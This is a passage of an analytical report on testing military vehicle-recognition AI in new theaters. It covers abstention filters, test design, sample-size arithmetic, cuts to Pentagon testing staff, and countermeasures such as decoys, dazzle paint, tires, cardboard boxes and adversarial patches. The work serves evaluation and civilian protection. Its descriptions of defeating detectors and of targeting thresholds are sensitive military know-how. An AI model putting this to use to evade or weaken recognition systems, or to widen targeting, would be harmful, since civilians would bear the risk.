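A familiarity filter has a mathematical limit. Let the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images be the sum, over all possible images, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 0 if the groups share no images and 1 if they look identical. For any filter,

share of familiar rejected + share of unfamiliar accepted ≥ overlap

If the overlap is 0.6 and the filter keeps 95 percent of familiar images, it must accept at least 55 percent of the unfamiliar ones, however well it is designed. Developers can reduce the overlap by using a better sensor, but not by improving the score.

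Even where the overlap is zero, no filter works for every unfamiliar object. Any useful filter accepts some range of images, and an object nobody thought of may produce images in that range. To exclude it, developers have to assume what unfamiliar objects look like before they know. Tests on ships, noise and tanks left out of training show how a filter handles those inputs, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle an untested object such as a snowplow.

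Concept shift is the extreme case of overlap. A Czech T-72 that looks exactly like the Russian T-72s in the training data correctly gets a high familiarity score, because the image is familiar. The filter also misses base-rate shift, since each image looks normal and only the proportions have changed. An enemy can also disguise a vehicle, which a later section covers.

### What a filter does for precision

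The invented detector in the populated area flagged about 77 of every 1,000 vehicles, 18 of them correctly and 59 wrongly, for a precision of 23 percent. Suppose the army adds a filter that keeps 95 percent of the right flags and removes 70 percent of the wrong ones:

precision = (18 × 0.95) / (18 × 0.95 + 59 × 0.30) = 17.1 / 34.8 = 49 percent

The filter more than doubles precision while rejecting about one real target. But this calculation assumes that all 59 wrong flags come from unfamiliar vehicles. If half come from civilian vehicles that look familiar, and the filter keeps 95 percent of those, precision reaches only 32 percent.

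The filter in the example is also rather good, with an AUROC of about 94 percent if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width. Inkawhich measured an AUROC of 84 percent for left-out vehicles. Under the same assumption, a filter with that AUROC would accept 59 percent of the wrong flags, and precision would be 33 percent.

Snow or a new viewing angle might make the real targets look unfamiliar too. If the good filter then keeps only half of them, precision is 34 percent and the system finds 9 of the 20 military vehicles instead of 17. A threshold that keeps 95 percent of familiar images at home may not keep 95 percent elsewhere, so the army has to test the filter locally as part of the whole system.

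### After the system declines

Someone has to decide in advance what happens when the system abstains. A tool for analysts can label the object "unfamiliar vehicle" instead of leaving the frame unmarked. For a weapon, the usual options are to hand the decision to an operator, break off the attack, or self-destruct. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy already requires something similar when a weapon can't complete an attack within its set time, area and other limits. The weapon must end the attack or get further input from an operator.

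Handing a declined flag to an operator works only if the operator has time and some information that the software lacked, such as a view from a second sensor. In the example, the filter declines about 42 of the 77 flags. If the drone passes 1,000 vehicles an hour and one person checks every flag, declined or not, that person has 47 seconds for each, the same as without the filter. Only about one in 47 of the declined flags is a real target, so operators would soon learn to dismiss them without looking. They would nearly always be right, but the army should then admit that the system is rejecting these objects without human review.

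Jamming can also cut a drone's link to its operator, and an army may have put recognition software on board for that reason. The designers then have to choose what the weapon does when it refers a target to the operator and receives no reply. If it attacks anyway, abstention only delays the attack. The safe rule for a weapon searching for vehicles on the ground is not to attack if no reply comes.

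Breaking off lets the weapon continue its search, and a second look from another angle may resolve the uncertainty. But repeated looks may also undermine the filter by giving an unfamiliar object more chances to pass. Suppose an unfamiliar truck has a 30 percent chance of passing on each look. If the looks were independent, its chance of passing at least once in five would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Real looks at one truck are not independent, so the true figure would be between 30 and 83 percent. Designers can prevent repeated looks from undermining the filter by having the weapon keep track of the objects it has declined, or by requiring consistent results from several looks before an attack.

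A munition that can't return needs somewhere to end its flight. It may harm nobody if it self-destructs over an empty field, but over a town it can drop explosives or burning debris on the people the filter was supposed to protect. Landing with the warhead disarmed avoids the explosion but may give the enemy a usable weapon. Planners should therefore choose a safe place before launch and reserve enough fuel or battery to get there, which leaves less time to search for targets.

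All of this makes abstention unpopular with the people who need the weapon. A commander hears about each declined tank that later opened fire, but seldom about the buses the system declined, so the natural response is to loosen the threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, keeping 99 percent of the real targets instead of 95 would catch less than one more target per 1,000 vehicles, but it would raise the number of wrong flags from about 18 to 33 and lower precision from 49 to 35 percent. A list of missed tanks doesn't show the extra wrong flags, so anyone who can change the threshold should have to see the numbers of both missed targets and wrong flags, and the system should record each change.

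The commander's objection is still serious, because a tank that a weapon declines to attack can kill soldiers, but how serious depends on the filter and the job. In the basic example, the filter removes one real target and 41 wrong flags, some of which might have been friendly vehicles. If snow makes it remove half the real targets, soldiers would be right to distrust it, and the army needs images of enemy vehicles in snow more than a debate about thresholds. For an air defense battery with a missile coming toward it, declining to fire is dangerous, and the crew needs another way to identify aircraft, such as a working radio system. For a drone searching for parked vehicles, declining a target often causes only a delay, because another drone or a person with binoculars can check it.

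## Testing the system on local data

A local test measures how often the whole system, including its filter and its operators, picks the wrong vehicles in the new theater. Other methods can only estimate this. In the earlier example of an army that wants to move its winter detector to a dry coast with a busy port, the testers have to set a pass mark, sample the traffic, label the images, run the system, report the results for each kind of vehicle and write a new operating envelope.

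### Choosing the pass mark in advance

Testers should write down the pass mark, the software version and the filter's threshold before they see any results. Otherwise, someone who needs the weapon can usually find a measure on which it did well. Testers should also limit retries, because an unacceptable system with a 5 percent chance of passing one test by luck has a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of five.

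The simplest pass mark is a fixed limit, such as a false-alarm rate under 2 percent. It's easy to check, but the right limit depends on the place. On the coast, the detector's precision was 31 percent at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, and would rise to 90 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. A fixed limit can also rule out software that makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers now doing the job.

Another option is parity with trained people in the same place. This may permit a very poor system in fog or at night, when people do poorly too. It also ignores how many vehicles the software examines:

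wrongful attacks = civilian vehicles seen × false-alarm rate × share of wrong flags approved for attack

Suppose soldiers see 1,000 civilian vehicles a day and wrongly flag 2 percent of them, and their commander approves attacks on 5 percent of those flagged. That makes one wrongful attack a day. If the commander approved the same share, software with half the false-alarm rate that examined 10,000 civilian vehicles a day would lead to five.

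An army could instead choose the option with the lowest expected harm, counting everyone who might be hurt. This could permit a detector with a high error rate if the army would otherwise shell the whole crossroads, and forbid an accurate one that would greatly increase the number of attacks. This approach is closest to what matters, but it depends on guesses about what the army would otherwise do, and almost any system looks good if the assumed alternative is reckless.

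A sensible compromise is to set a ceiling for each group of civilians and then compare expected harm among the options that meet every ceiling. Testers can verify that an option meets the ceilings, and the comparison accounts for volume.

### Sampling the traffic

The sample should match the roads, hours and weather in which the army will use the system. Testers can divide the region into areas such as the port, the market and the farmland, then pick places and times at random within each. They can film extra ambulances, as long as they weight each type of vehicle by its share of the traffic when they calculate the overall rate.

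Footage from past strikes is convenient but makes a bad test sample. Drones filmed those places because somebody suspected a target there. The footage therefore contains too many military vehicles and too few ordinary streets, which would make the system's precision look higher than it is.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that testers withhold from developers. The set must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. However, the manual allows synthetic data, so a program could apparently meet the requirement with simulated pictures of the coast.

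Testers should also search for failures. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, warns that average performance describes these systems poorly and that standard test plans tend to miss the worst cases. It recommends red-teaming, in which testers use each result to choose the next case. If the detector flags a fuel tanker, they might try longer tankers, then tankers at dusk. They have to keep these results separate from the random sample, because cases chosen to cause failures don't show the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

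### How many vehicles are enough

If the false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors among n independent civilian vehicles is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, testers need enough vehicles to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p), rounded up

To show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 2 percent, the system must classify 149 test vehicles without an error. For a ceiling of 0.1 percent, it must classify 2,995. Dividing 3 by the ceiling gives nearly the same numbers.

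A test that allows no errors will also fail many good systems. The table shows how a larger sample makes a detector more likely to pass when its true false-alarm rate is 0.5 percent, a quarter of the 2 percent ceiling.

| Errors allowed | Vehicles needed | Chance that this detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |

Each group of civilian vehicles needs its own sample. Testing ambulances, buses and farm vehicles against the 2 percent ceiling takes at least 447 vehicles, 149 of each. Testing them against a 0.1 percent ceiling takes at least 8,985, including 2,995 ambulances, which is probably more ambulances than the region has. The same arithmetic applies to the pass/fail test for protected emblems proposed in Just Security. If the system made no errors on ten marked ambulances, that would show only that its error rate for them is below 26 percent.

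Video makes samples look larger than they are, because twenty frames of one bus are not twenty buses. If N is the number of frames, m the number per vehicle, and ρ the correlation between errors on frames of the same vehicle, then

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 20 frames of each of 100 vehicles and a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same vehicle, the 2,000 frames count as about 190 independent examples. A tester who saw no errors and treated all 2,000 frames as independent would report a false-alarm rate below 0.15 percent, but with 190 examples the limit is about 1.6 percent. Filming each vehicle for longer hardly helps, because at this correlation each vehicle counts as at most two independent examples.

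The formula is only approximate when errors are this rare. A cautious tester would count just the 100 vehicles, which would put the limit at 3 percent, above the ceiling. A delivery van that passes every morning would count once. Vehicles filmed on a single afternoon also share light and weather, so testers need footage from several days.

### Finding out what the images show

To score the system, testers need to know what each vehicle really was. On a coast that their own side or an ally controls, they can send people to look, or drive known vehicles past the drone. They can't do this in enemy territory, where even the results of an attack may be unclear. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that in May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes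 on schools and hospitals in Iran. He knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, while Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. A command that can't establish what its own missiles hit will also struggle to tell whether a truck in last week's video belonged to a farmer.

The usual substitute is to have analysts label the video, but they may make the same mistakes as the software. Before the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the US military believed that an aid worker was loading explosives into his car, but according to Just Security, he was loading water jugs. If the people who made that mistake had labeled a test set, software that made the same mistake would have been scored as correct.

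A failing system can pass the test if the analysts who label the data make the same mistakes as the system. Suppose a detector flags 30 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as military, a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. If the analysts also label 20 of those 30 as military, the test shows 10 false alarms among 980 civilian vehicles, or about 1 percent.

Labelers should work without seeing the system's output and should use evidence the system doesn't have, such as a second sensor, later footage of where the vehicle went, or advice from people who have lived in the region. Two labelers should label each vehicle independently. They also need an "unknown" label, and testers should report the false-alarm rate both with and without the unknowns counted as civilian. If the two rates differ greatly, the test hasn't established how often the system mistakes civilian vehicles for targets.

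Labelers have to check the vehicles that the system ignored as well as the ones it flagged, because checking only the flagged ones measures precision but not recall. If two people each spend two minutes on each of 3,000 vehicles, the work takes 200 hours, or a week for five analysts. That is a modest amount of work for a weapons program, though confirming what vehicles behind enemy lines actually were could take far more.

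### Running the whole system with its operators

A detector that passes tests on its own can still fail as part of a weapon. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to evaluate the model together with its hardware and the people who use it, and to consider the effects of compressing it. A model that developers have shrunk to fit a drone's processor may make different mistakes from the original they tested on a server.

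Some errors occur after the system has labeled a target. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) drew on several thousand incidents of civilian harm for their CNA report, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. In one problem they describe, operators start by tracking a threat vehicle and end up following a civilian one. In another, people walk into the target area while the operators concentrate on the target. A test that uses only still images can't reproduce either error. Lewis and Ilachinski also note that Australia's armed forces have run field experiments on recognizing protected symbols, so at least one military has found field trials practical.

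Testers need separate results for the abstention filter. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a similar design, in which a monitor determines whether to use the model's output or switch to a safer alternative. Testers must verify that the monitor detects in real time when the model is unreliable, and that the alternative works when it takes over. If the alternative is a person, testers must check for fatigue, slow responses and bias.

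During tests, operators should work at the speed and for the hours they would in war. Suppose the software wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles, and operators working without it wrongly approve 5 percent. If those errors were independent, both the software and the operators would mistake 0.1 percent of civilian vehicles for targets. But people may well misidentify the same trucks the software does. If operators approve half of the wrong flags, the figure is 1 percent, ten times as high. Testers therefore have to measure the combined error rate instead of multiplying the two separate rates.

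### A fair comparison with people

If the system must perform as well as people to pass, the people have to do the same task. They should see the same vehicles through the same sensor, with the same time limit and the same share of military traffic. They should be soldiers trained for this theater, and they must not see the software's answers. Reports of the best-known figures, 84 percent for soldiers and about 60 percent for Maven, don't give enough detail to tell whether the comparison met these conditions.

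Testers should compare soldiers alone, software alone, and soldiers using the software. Nobody should judge the same clip twice, since they might remember it. The software and the soldiers also need comparable thresholds, because a stricter threshold can always lower the software's false-alarm rate by making it miss more targets. One solution is to set the software's threshold so that it finds the same share of targets as the soldiers do, then compare false-alarm rates.

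In the field, soldiers would also have radio reports and could ask for another look. A comparison that takes these away measures who is better at reading images, which is useful to a developer. A commander choosing between two ways of finding targets needs a comparison in which each method has everything it would have in the field.

A small test can't show that the software is as accurate as soldiers. If soldiers make two errors on 149 vehicles and the software makes four, the difference could easily be chance, but the software's true error rate could also be twice as high. Testers should decide beforehand how much worse than soldiers the software can be and still be acceptable. Suppose both have a true false-alarm rate of 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the software's rate is no more than 1 percentage point higher, testers would need the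 soldiers and the software to each judge about 2,400 independent civilian vehicles. Fewer are enough if both judge the same vehicles and tend to make the same mistakes.

### Trials without weapons

An army can test the system in the new theater without connecting it to any weapon. The drone films real traffic, the software flags vehicles, and operators record what they would have done, but nobody acts on the flags. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for iterative evaluation as such systems gain capabilities, and a surveillance-only trial is a good early step.

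Unlike simulation, a trial on local data includes the local trucks, the real haze over the port, the actual share of military vehicles, and the number of flags an operator has to handle in an hour. It would also show how often the filter rejects familiar targets in the new light. If the system flags every refrigerated truck leaving the docks, the army can discover the error without killing a driver.

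But operators may approve targets more freely when they know no strike will follow, or more carefully because they are being graded. The trial also can't show how civilians will behave once attacks begin, when they may travel at night or flee in long columns. It doesn't test the last seconds of a munition's dive, when the vehicle appears on camera from a new angle and at close range. And if few enemy vehicles are present, the trial provides little evidence about recall.

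Even if the system is disconnected from weapons during the trial, its flags could still end up in a target database. The army should store the trial's output where the people who plan strikes can't use it, and decide beforehand what analysts may do if they see an actual attack being prepared.

### From results to a new envelope

A single false-alarm rate can hide the system's poor performance on one group. The table gives an invented result for 3,000 civilian vehicles on the coast, with a false-alarm ceiling of 2 percent. The last column shows the highest rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence.

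| Group | Vehicles | Wrong flags | Measured rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and vans | 2,020 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Trucks | 500 | 6 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Buses | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Farm vehicles | 160 | 5 | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| Ambulances | 20 | 0 | 0% | 14% |
| All | 3,000 | 12 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The system passes easily overall, but when each vehicle type is judged separately, only cars, vans and buses pass. Farm vehicles clearly fail. The measured error rate for trucks is below the ceiling, but the sample is too small to show that the true rate is also below it. The result for ambulances is nearly worthless, even though the system made no errors on them.

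The army could approve the system only outside the farming areas, require another sensor to confirm anything flagged as a military truck, and not use the system with weapons until it has been tested on more ambulances. Approving it only "for cars and buses" can't solve the problem, because the army doesn't choose which vehicles drive past.

The envelope should also name the tested version of the software. Testers can't safely assume that the system works in conditions between the ones they tested. A detector that works at 200 and 500 meters may fail at 350. According to the Pentagon's guidebook, an aircraft's performance usually changes smoothly inside its envelope, but a learned model's failures can be scattered throughout.

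### Who tests, and the cuts since 2025

In the United States, each military service has its own test organization. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), inside the Pentagon, oversees their test plans and reports to Congress. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes former Pentagon acquisition chief William LaPlante as saying this oversight matters because program managers and the people who built a weapon may not tell you whether you tested it properly.

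In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions and that the change would save $300 million a year. Figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, add up to 89 positions before the cut, rather than 126, and 30 in June 2025. By January 2026, the number of authorized positions had risen to 45.

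The office had 265 programs on its oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some of the removals were harmless, because the Pentagon had canceled or merged the programs. But staff told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Coverage is thinnest for programs on a fast-track route to fielding. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February the list included 15 of roughly 110 such programs.

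Outsiders can also see fewer of the test results. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon's testing office removed all its public reports from its website. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that a separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February.

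The cuts to civilian protection staff affect local testing more directly, because these staff study who lives in a theater and how those people behave. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and Central Command's team from 10 to one. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Army had stopped funding a civilian harm database that was due to open in October 2025. The Army had also stopped funding instructors who taught staff to challenge a plan's assumptions. The program had problems before the cuts, including slow hiring and weak oversight. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires. The Joint Staff disputed several findings but, according to the inspector general, gave no new evidence.

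Software may replace some of this work. According to The Intercept, an AI assistant cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise, and one defense official said that a related tool in Maven gave civilians better protection. Neither claim includes a measure of how often the assessments were right.

A local test depends on people who can tell a farmer's truck from a military one, and on others who can reject a weak test plan. The Pentagon now has far fewer of both. None of this proves that it has fielded a particular detector without a proper local test. The services still have their own testers, and much of their work is secret.

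## Keeping up with an enemy that changes its equipment and tactics

A local test measures how a system performs against the vehicles the enemy was using when testers filmed them, but the enemy can change those vehicles the following week. Weather and terrain change too, but not in response to the detector. An army watches which of its trucks survive and makes others like them. The better a detector works, the more reason the enemy has to change the features it looks for, so past accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy next month.

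The enemy also needs only one disguise that works. Suppose each disguise has a 10 percent chance of defeating a detector completely. The detector would still find about 90 percent of vehicles if their disguises were picked at random. But an enemy that tries 20 disguises has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.9²⁰), and can then use it on every vehicle. In practice, the enemy seldom knows why a truck survived, since there may have been no drone overhead that day. That slows the search, but paint is cheap and an army has many trucks to test disguises on.

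### Decoys in Kosovo

Armies fooled human observers long before target-recognition software existed. During NATO's 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces hid their armor and set out mock tanks, guns and bridges. When the campaign ended in June, the Pentagon said that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. A NATO review in September counted 93 successful strikes on tanks. In May 2000, Newsweek reported that an unpublished US Air Force survey had found only 14 destroyed tanks on the ground.

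These counts imply that between 12 and 78 percent of the 120 tanks originally claimed were real hits. The range is wide partly because the counts measure different things. NATO defended its figure by pointing out that the Yugoslav army had time to remove wrecks, which makes the ground survey's count a minimum. Decoys explain only part of the difference, because pilots also sometimes missed or reported the same tank twice.

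An army that judges a recognition system by its own strike reports could make the same mistake. A drone that hits a mock tank sends back video of something tank-shaped exploding, and the army counts the strike as a success. The system's precision then appears high even after the enemy has learned to lower it with decoys.

Hitting a decoy in an empty field wastes a bomb but harms nobody. A worse error occurred on April 14, when NATO aircraft attacked a convoy of refugees near Djakovica, many of them on tractors and trailers, and killed more than 70 civilians. The pilots believed they were attacking military vehicles. They were flying at about 15,000 feet, mostly to avoid air defenses, and searching for an army that had scattered and hidden. Nobody can show that the hiding caused the error, but a line of tractors is easiest to mistake for military vehicles under those conditions.

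### Tires, paint and improvised armor

In the fall of 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tires laid across their wings. The base is about 300 miles from Ukraine, and Ukrainian drones had attacked it repeatedly. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tires might confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones, but called the tires' effectiveness unknown.

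A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported that explanation. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes her as saying that with tires on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her larger complaint was that if an army takes six months to adjust its model, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break it again.

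Moore gave no test results, and no public report shows that a missile missed a bomber because of tires. Her statement is good evidence that the problem is real for some models, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. The risk to civilians is also low in this case because few of them are on a bomber base.

In late May 2026, pictures spread of Russian military trucks painted with bold black-and-white stripes. Ukraine had stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometers behind the front, on roads that civilians also use, according to RFE/RL. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster that the paint makes the trucks look unlike anything in the classifier's training images. He expected any one design to work only briefly before developers retrained the model and the Russians repainted the trucks. A later picture showed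 a swirling pattern instead of stripes.

It is unclear whether the stripes worked. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) cites a pro-Russian military channel that thought them unlikely to affect the software in current attack drones. An expert quoted in France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said the effect would depend on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on how drones combine daylight and thermal cameras. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology program, told RFE/RL that it was continuously adapting to new camouflage but would not discuss specifics.

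A Ukrainian soldier also told Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that the AI can put a box around a target a kilometer away that the pilot may not even see. This is one enthusiastic soldier's account, but it fits the idea that camouflage designed to fool people may not fool software, and vice versa. Humphreys noted that a person can easily see through the stripes.

Improvised armor is meant to stop explosives, but it also changes a vehicle's appearance. Crews on both sides have welded cages over their turrets, and since 2024 some Russian tanks have gone into battle under sheet-metal sheds that hide the turret altogether. To a model trained on clean photographs of a T-72, a vehicle covered this way may look more like a farm building than a tank. No one seems to have published a recognition test on these vehicles, so the size of the effect is unknown.

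### The Marines and the robot

In the best-known case of people defeating a detector, US Marines used no special equipment. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent six days training a robot's detector on a squad of Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* takes the story from a 2023 book by the defense analyst Paul Scharre.

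Here the place, the sensor and the people were the same as in training, and only the people's behavior changed. If the eight attempts were independent, we could be 95 percent confident that the detector's recall against these tactics was below 31 percent. They weren't independent, because the Marines could share ideas, but soldiers in a war share ideas too.

The account comes from Phil Root, who managed Squad X, DARPA's program of technology for infantry (DARPA, 2018). He had little reason to invent a failure of his agency's own detector, but the story is an anecdote without published data, and the detector is years old. A newer one might well notice a person walking disguised as a tree. The story is less dated as evidence that people who knew nothing about the network's weights could beat it in one day.

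### Engineered patterns and simple concealment

Researchers have put far more effort into studying a subtler threat, the adversarial attack. An attacker uses a neural network's internal workings to calculate a pattern that makes the network give the wrong answer. In a famous example, researchers printed a plastic turtle with a pattern that made software label it a rifle.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues asked whether an enemy could use such patterns to hide something valuable from American surveillance. In computer tests, the attacks cut a simple network's accuracy on small everyday photographs from about 73 percent to 8 percent when the attacker knew everything about the network. Accuracy fell to 18 percent when the attacker had neither the network nor its training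 data and had to build a substitute.

They then attached printed patterns to a Jeep and drove it around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. Digital versions of the patterns had cut three models' detection to nearly zero, but the printed ones interfered with the models only when the drone flew low. Above roughly 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance from much farther away.

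A radar simulation gave a similar result. Adding strong reflectors to vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, and retraining the detector on such images raised its score to 56. Reflectors also attract attention because they appear as bright spots in radar images.

The report concludes that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic papers imply, and that cheaper, simpler methods often work better. The other cases in this section support that, because using tires, paint, sheet metal and a cardboard box required no knowledge of any particular neural network. Protecting a model's weights is sensible for other reasons, but it doesn't stop an enemy from using a fir tree as a disguise.

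This reassurance is limited, because RAND's imagined sensors watch from a great distance and people review every detection. A small attack drone ends its flight a few meters from the target, so the argument about distance is much weaker for it. Zhang and colleagues also studied only how an enemy might hide real targets, and left decoys for later work. An enemy might prefer to make harmless objects look like targets, as with the turtle. Senator Gallego's warning that an enemy could provoke attacks on civilians or allies concerns this kind of deception, which RAND's results don't address.

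One of the report's calculations also shows how a defense against concealment can raise the risk to civilians. Zhang and colleagues argue that even if a pattern fooled the software 99 percent of the time, the software would still identify a moving vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is enough to track it. But if one frame in 100 is enough, a civilian truck that the software mislabels in 1 percent of frames will also look like a target every 3.3 seconds. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. They usually aren't, so some trucks would trigger almost no false detections and others a great many.

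### From missed targets to wrongful ones

An enemy's disguises can lead to wrongful targeting because of how the other side responds to them. A disguise that works, such as stripes on a truck, makes the recognition system miss a real target, which does not itself lead to an attack on a civilian.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles a day use a road behind the front, 100 of them military. A detector finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian ones. Then the enemy repaints its trucks, and the detector finds only 45. Operators can find the missed trucks by lowering the score at which the detector flags a vehicle, but it will then also flag more civilian vehicles. The table shows how many more, assuming the scores of military and civilian vehicles follow bell curves of equal width.

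| Situation | Military vehicles found, of 100 | Civilian vehicles flagged, of 900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repainting | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| After it, same threshold | 45 | 18 | 71% |
| Threshold lowered to find 70 | 70 | 72 | 49% |
| Threshold lowered to find 90 | 90 | 233 | 28% |

Even if nobody changes the threshold, precision falls a little, because the system makes fewer correct flags and just as many false alarms. Loosening the threshold enough to restore the original recall flags 13 times as many civilian vehicles. The unit would see its kills return to normal, but would notice the rise in civilian flags only if it counted them separately. Operators would also be tempted to loosen the abstention filter, because it would reject the repainted trucks as unfamiliar.

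Developers can also broaden the range of targets a model flags. If it no longer recognizes a particular military truck under new paint, they might train it to flag any heavy truck. The model would then find the repainted truck, but it would also flag civilian trucks, such as those carrying grain. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a model trained to find military buses must not start picking out school buses. He wants the list of permitted targets to stay narrow, but each successful disguise gives developers a reason to widen it.

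A better response is to collect images of the repainted trucks and train the model on them and on images of civilian trucks from the same roads. This teaches the model to recognize the disguise without making it less strict about everything else. Collecting images and retraining takes longer than changing a threshold, which an operator may be able to do in seconds while the trucks are still arriving.

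No public case documents this whole sequence, from disguise to lower threshold to civilian death. Each step is plausible, and the arithmetic is sound if the assumptions hold, but armies don't publish their threshold settings. Brave1 says that a person always authorizes Ukrainian strikes, and this check may stop many false detections from becoming attacks. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, where Humphreys works, wrote in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that remote operators still fly the drones on the battlefield, and it expected software to do more of the work.

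There are already exceptions. One is the Russian Molniya drone that hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, killing three people. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its target itself. There is no public information on what the software identified the target as, or on whether its makers meant it to attack gas stations, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a recognition error, a category drawn too broadly, or a deliberate choice.

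### Soldiers in civilian vehicles

Armored vehicles have become so vulnerable to drones in Ukraine that soldiers increasingly travel without them. Russian troops have attacked on motorcycles and in ordinary cars, and Ukrainian units rely heavily on pickups and vans, many of them donated. This is the most dangerous adaptation for civilians because it causes concept shift, meaning that a white van looks the same as before but is now more likely to carry soldiers.

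The right label then depends on where the van is. Suppose 50 vans a day use a road near the front, and soldiers are in 45 of them. On a road 100 kilometers back, soldiers are in 20 of 1,000 vans. A model that treats every van as a target would be right 90 percent of the time on the first road and 2 percent on the second. Better images can't solve this, because the vans look identical whether or not soldiers are inside.

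Training on combat footage can make wrongful targeting more likely. If nearly every van in the footage carried soldiers, the model learns that vans are targets. That is correct for that stretch of front, but it becomes wrong when the army extends its drones' range, the front moves toward a town, or a foreign buyer uses the model elsewhere.

Some current systems already use very general categories. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of an attack drone by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. Its network learned from hours of combat footage to recognize "vehicles, light-armored vehicles, tanks, and flying objects". In the test, the drone locked onto a dilapidated car that an employee was driving down a dirt road, then steered itself toward the car. The company says people choose the targets, and the pilot did so in this test.

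In this design, the software locates vehicles and the pilot decides whether they are military. This division of labor is reasonable, and probably safer than relying on a model that is supposed to recognize military cars. It stops being safe if the same network later runs on a drone that picks its own targets, because the network detects vehicles without identifying who is inside.

A car built for civilians can become a lawful target when soldiers use it to reach the fighting, but other cars of the same model stay protected. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not making an effective contribution to military action. For a van, the evidence that removes the doubt has to come from outside the classifier: soldiers seen getting in, a weapon mounted on the back, or the van's route from a known position.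 Each takes time to observe, and a model that labels single frames can't use most of this evidence.

Dazzle paint on army trucks is safer for civilians than a switch to plain white vans. As long as only the army stripes its trucks, a human operator can recognize a striped truck as military. An army in plain white vans would be harder for both people and software to tell from the civilians around it.

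### How quickly models go out of date

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how fast recognition models lose accuracy in Ukraine, so the evidence is indirect. Moore's six months and one day were an illustration, and Humphreys's "brief shelf life" was an expert's judgment. The change from stripes to swirls shows that the Russians altered their paint within weeks, but not how either pattern affected detectors.

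CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, partly because they can quickly retrain them when battlefield conditions change. This is some evidence that developers expect their models to become outdated quickly. However, small models also run on cheap chips, so companies might prefer them even if the enemy never changed its equipment or tactics.

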